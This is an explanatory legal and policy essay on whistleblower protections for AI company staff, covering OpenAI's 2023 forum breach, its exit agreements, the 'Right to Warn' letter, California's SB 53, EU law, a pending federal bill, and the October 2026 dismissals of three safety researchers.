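Whistleblower protection usually covers reports of illegal conduct. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the breach, so an employee who complained only that the company was keeping it quiet would have had a weak claim to protection. But the break-in itself was a crime, so an employee who reported it to law enforcement might have had a stronger claim.

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code forbids employers to punish staff for reporting a violation of the law to certain recipients, including government agencies, law enforcement and people with authority over the employee. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone, not necessarily the employer, has broken the law. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian* (2015), a dental practice dismissed an employee after she told the police that a colleague might have stolen her wedding ring at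 work. A California appeal court upheld the jury's award in her favour, although she had not accused the practice itself of theft. An OpenAI employee dismissed for telling the FBI about the intruder could have made a similar argument.

Two federal laws protect people who report suspected violations of the law to the government. One makes it a crime to retaliate against people, including by interfering with their jobs, for giving law enforcement truthful information about a possible federal offence. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, but prosecutors decide whether to bring a case. The other, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The employee could therefore have told the FBI what the stolen posts contained, if agents needed to know.

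Staff had less protection when they raised concerns inside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner complained of weak security in a memo to board members. Weak security is not in itself illegal, so Section 1102.5 probably did not cover the memo. A memo that reported the break-in would more likely have been covered, though a court might have asked whether a director of the nonprofit counts as a person with authority over an employee of the business.

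Going to a newspaper was the riskiest choice, because neither Section 1102.5 nor the trade secrets law covers disclosures to journalists. Federal labour law protects some employees who talk to the press about their working conditions, but the theft of model designs would be hard to describe as a working condition. California and New York limit courts' power to make journalists name their sources, but those limits do not stop an employer from searching its own systems for the leaker.

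No OpenAI employee is known to have gone to the FBI. Some may have assumed that the executives had already done so, and few engineers know the Labor Code. Employees also risked losing money, because much of their pay was equity (a share in the company's value), and OpenAI had given itself the power to take it away.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The terms also forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the part they had already earned.

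The threat worked because OpenAI was private, so its employees could not sell their equity on a stock market and had to wait for sales that the company organised. OpenAI could make a former employee's equity worthless in practice, without cancelling it, by excluding them from those sales. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and expected to give up equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

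Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman and dated 10 April 2023, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Altman may have signed them without reading every clause. But executives told the staff about the breach that same month, so OpenAI had the power to cancel employees' equity while they were deciding whether to talk.

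Within days of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released them from non-disparagement agreements unless these were mutual. In August, Altman repeated that the company had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling equity, according to an article carried by CapEdge, a financial information site.

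After the release, a former employee could say that OpenAI's security was poor but could not reveal the breach, because confidentiality agreements remained in force. But people who fear for their savings are likely to avoid journalists altogether, so the release may still have made some former employees more willing to talk. The Times published its story about the breach six weeks after the release, but it didn't say whether its two sources were former employees.

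Anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. The Washington Post reported the complaint in July 2024. Federal rules forbid anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had done this in several ways:

- Its non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC.
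- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to give up their right to the rewards that the SEC pays whistleblowers.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The complaint had a recent precedent in the SEC's September 2023 case against Monolith Resources, a private energy company. The SEC fined Monolith $225,000 for exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower rewards, though it did not find that the company had stopped anyone from reporting. OpenAI therefore could not rely on being private, or on never having enforced its terms, as a defense.

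Even a successful complaint would have helped only people with something to report to the SEC. The theft of the forum posts was not a securities violation, and neither was OpenAI's silence about it, unless that silence misled investors. But an employee who read a ban on speaking to federal authorities without permission might well have concluded that it also covered the FBI.

Members of Congress took up the complaint. Whistleblowers Blog reported that five senators led by Brian Schatz asked Altman about agreements that might have kept staff from warning regulators. In their letter, which Schatz's office published, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and channels for whistleblowers. They asked whether OpenAI followed those practices itself, and to whom its own channels reported. Another senator asked in August for records of employees' requests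 to make disclosures, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Those records could show whether OpenAI had used the consent rule in its contracts.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, a month before the public learned of the forum breach, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these focus on illegal activity and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them, a description that fits the forum breach well.

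In the letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, they asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public too, provided they protect trade secrets.
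4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The third and fourth requests differ in what an employee may reveal. Under the third, an employee could have said publicly that an intruder had got into OpenAI's messages and taken research, without describing the research. If a company objected that the break-in was itself confidential, the fourth would have covered the disclosure, but only if the employee had tried other routes first. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, concerns should go through it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

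OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), it also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety and security committee led by members of its board. The hotline would have met part of the second request, but it was OpenAI's own, so an employee who thought executives were wrong to keep the breach from the FBI would have been asking the same company to reconsider. The independent organisation in the letter was meant to solve this problem.

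The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would judge for themselves when the other processes had failed. An employee with a weak grievance could use this right to publish valuable secrets, and so could a spy. A safer version would let people reveal that a danger exists but not technical details, which would have been enough to report the forum breach.

### California's SB 53

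SB 53 has protected some employees since the start of 2026. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53 itself. It also may not make a contract that prevents such reports.

Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered. An engineer who guards model weights would probably qualify, but a salesperson who heard about a breach at an all-staff meeting would not. Aschenbrenner could have argued that his work on the superalignment team qualified him too.

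Under SB 53, his memo might have counted as a report of a violation. The law requires OpenAI to publish a safety framework that describes how it secures unreleased model weights. If he had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was not following its framework, the law would now protect him for telling someone with authority over him. The part of his memo about algorithmic secrets would be harder to count as such a report, because the law does not require the framework to cover how the company protects them.

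If SB 53 had covered the memo, it could also have changed the outcome of Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI. Under the law, an employee first has to show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak, rather than warning him again, because it had already warned him about the memo. If a jury believed him, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have dismissed him for the alleged leak alone.

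SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who reported the forum breach to the FBI, although the law lists federal authorities among the permitted recipients, along with California's attorney general, the employee's managers, and colleagues with authority to fix the problem. The breach did not violate SB 53, and a danger would count only if it came from OpenAI's own models, which probably excludes a rival's use of the stolen methods. The employee would have to rely on Section 1102.5, as in 2023. SB 53 slightly strengthens that older law by forbidding developers to make contracts that block reports protected by Section 1102.5.

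Neither law covers disclosures to a newspaper. A covered employee who wants to stay anonymous can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline or the internal channel that SB 53 requires of large developers. If the employee uses the internal channel, the company must send them monthly updates on its investigation. At least every quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

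This channel would have suited Aschenbrenner because his concern would have reached the board anonymously. It would have helped less with the forum breach, since the directors already knew about it. It also accepts only concerns about catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53, though a company can choose to accept others.

### Protection in the European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. It covers current and former employees, contractors and job applicants. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but people may go straight to an authority instead. The AI Office in Brussels began accepting reports of AI Act violations through an anonymous online tool in November 2025. Since August 2026, the directive has also protected people who report such violations.

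The directive suits security complaints better than California's law does. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to have adequate cybersecurity, so an employee can report weak security as a possible violation in itself. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without strictly breaking them. An employee at OpenAI's Irish subsidiary who wrote a memo like Aschenbrenner's today would have a fair claim to protection, at least for the warnings about model weights. Protection for a complaint about the forum would be less certain, because the Act requires providers to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and staff discussions may not count as either.

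The directive even protects public disclosure, including to the press, if the person first told an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. It also protects disclosure if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if going to the authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work. No American law on AI offers similar protection.

However, the protection depends on where someone works. Employees in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but European countries enforce the directive through their own employment laws, which generally do not cover jobs in the United States. A report to the FBI would not be protected either, because the FBI is not one of the authorities the directive recognises.

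OpenAI accepted a softer commitment when it signed the EU's Code of Practice, and this one could matter more to its American staff. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore ask OpenAI about retaliation, but the Code does not give a dismissed employee in California grounds to sue.

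### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, comes closest to covering the events of 2023. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and two representatives introduced a companion bill in the House. It has not become law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

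The bill would protect employees and contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability", which it defines as a security lapse that could let a foreign entity acquire emerging AI technology, including by theft. Some OpenAI employees feared almost exactly this after the forum breach. A report would be protected even if nobody had broken the law and no foreign entity had taken anything. The bill would also cover reports of violations of federal law and of failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

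Employees could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people inside the company with authority to act. A dismissed employee could seek reinstatement and double back pay by complaining to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department did not decide in time. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away, so OpenAI's old exit agreements could not have blocked a report.

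For the memo and the two hypothetical reports of the breach, the laws and the bill compare as follows.

| Source of protection | Aschenbrenner's memo to the board | Telling the FBI about the forum breach | Telling a newspaper about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force in 2023 | Probably not | Probably | No |
| SB 53, since January 2026 | Perhaps, for the part about weights | No, but the older law still applies | No |
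| EU law, for staff employed there | Perhaps | No, though the AI Office would be a permitted recipient | Only as a last resort |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Probably | Probably | No |

The table has no column for outside safety organisations because none of these American laws names them as recipients, although the "Right to Warn" signatories had asked for such an organisation to be included. This omission from the laws became important in October 2026.

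### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. An OpenAI spokesperson said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026) and that the company's investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

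Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two nonprofits in the outside review. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and said the company had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR.

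On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. They said that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni was working with people at other companies to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that humans can still follow a model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

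Wang's case sounds different. According to Forlini, OpenAI told her the reason was her access to an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues explained that the executive had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. If the email access is the whole case against her, it has nothing to do with an outside safety group.

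The three also addressed two rumours in the letter. They denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra models to The Information, a technology news site, and said nobody had ever asked them about a board-level memo they had allegedly shared.

OpenAI replied publicly the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes it as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI did not say which information or policies. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

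More of the case against them emerged later in October. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), they were suspected of leaking model designs. OpenAI had already let Greenblatt see unredacted transcripts as one of the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack. The dispute may therefore be about whether the three told him more than OpenAI had agreed to show him.

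Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman about the case on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave him until 13 November to respond to 11 sets of questions, but individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer.

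According to Constantin, the three say that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They presumably mean that they never did so without permission, since Korbak's job was to help METR with an investigation based on confidential transcripts.

### Was it retaliation?

Public criticism alone probably did not cause the dismissals. Korbak had posted on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and happy to be allowed to say so, as quoted in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A day earlier, Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill everyone above ten per cent. But by the three researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower AI development, and the company clearly did not dismiss them all.

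Disappearing messages also give OpenAI reasonable grounds for suspicion. A company that finds them in a chat with an outsider cannot tell whether its employee sent gossip or the design of its next model. But security-minded people often use them for an innocent reason, to leave less for a thief to find on a lost phone, so the missing messages don't prove either side's case.

OpenAI's position is weak mainly because it has given no details. It could have named the policies that the three broke without revealing secrets. The researchers also say the rules it relied on were changing while they worked, and it dismissed Wang at the same time for what she says was an IT fault. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI also dismissed, said that he too had removed the sensitive parts of a document before showing it to outside researchers. In both cases OpenAI may have been enforcing a reasonable rule, but staff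 couldn't clearly tell in advance how much editing was enough.

All three seem likely to qualify as covered employees under SB 53. But even if they could prove that OpenAI dismissed them for what they told METR or Redwood, the law would probably not protect them, because neither organisation is an authority or part of the company. They would have a stronger claim if they had reported a catastrophic danger to a manager and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal. A manager's knowledge that Korbak was talking to METR would not be enough, because the law protects the report to the manager.

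### Secrecy as a security measure

OpenAI has good reason to limit what its staff share. If Free Press Journal's description is right, the company feared losing model designs, which is also what the 2023 intruder took. Every copy of a secret needs protecting, even one held by a trustworthy safety researcher. To use invented figures, suppose the yearly chance of a theft is 10 per cent at OpenAI and 20 per cent at a small nonprofit with fewer security staff. If both hold the same secret and the risks are independent, the chance that someone steals it from at least one of them is 28 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). Sharing a secret can therefore make theft much more likely, even when the recipient is a well-meaning organisation.

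Spies can also pose as whistleblowers, or persuade real ones to send them documents. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a conference room. A company that let staff send internal material to any outsider they trusted would have trouble spotting such a person in time.

But the same controls make it easier to hide a breach, even if nobody intends a cover-up. In the earlier cost model, disclosure was the better choice when each of 400 employees had a 2 in 1,000 chance of telling a journalist. If a few well-publicised dismissals halve each person's chance, the chance of exposure falls from 55 to 33 per cent and silence becomes cheaper. If each person's chance stays at 2 in 1,000 but the company tells only 100 people, the chance of exposure falls to 18 per cent.

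The forum breach became public only because two people spoke anonymously to the Times. They had no legal protection for doing so, although the published article contained nothing that a competitor could use to train a model. The warnings before the Hugging Face attack also became public through the Times, which saw employees' emails. The lawmakers said OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings in a letter to Casar on 31 August, so Congress learned of them from the newspaper.

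Company secrets and the fact of a theft therefore need different rules. Staff rarely need to reveal how a model works in order to report that someone broke in, how the company responded, or whether it told the authorities. A company could publish that distinction in its policy, which would partly provide the clear rules on outside contacts that Korbak and colleagues asked for.

An authority that can keep secrets is a better recipient for technical details than a journalist or a nonprofit. The federal bill would protect employees who report to such an authority, but it would leave them no further recourse if the agency did nothing. Europe's directive lets them go public in that case. If a similar rule had covered security failures in California, an employee who went to an authority in April 2023 and saw no action could have told a newspaper by October at the latest, about nine months before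 the Times published its story.
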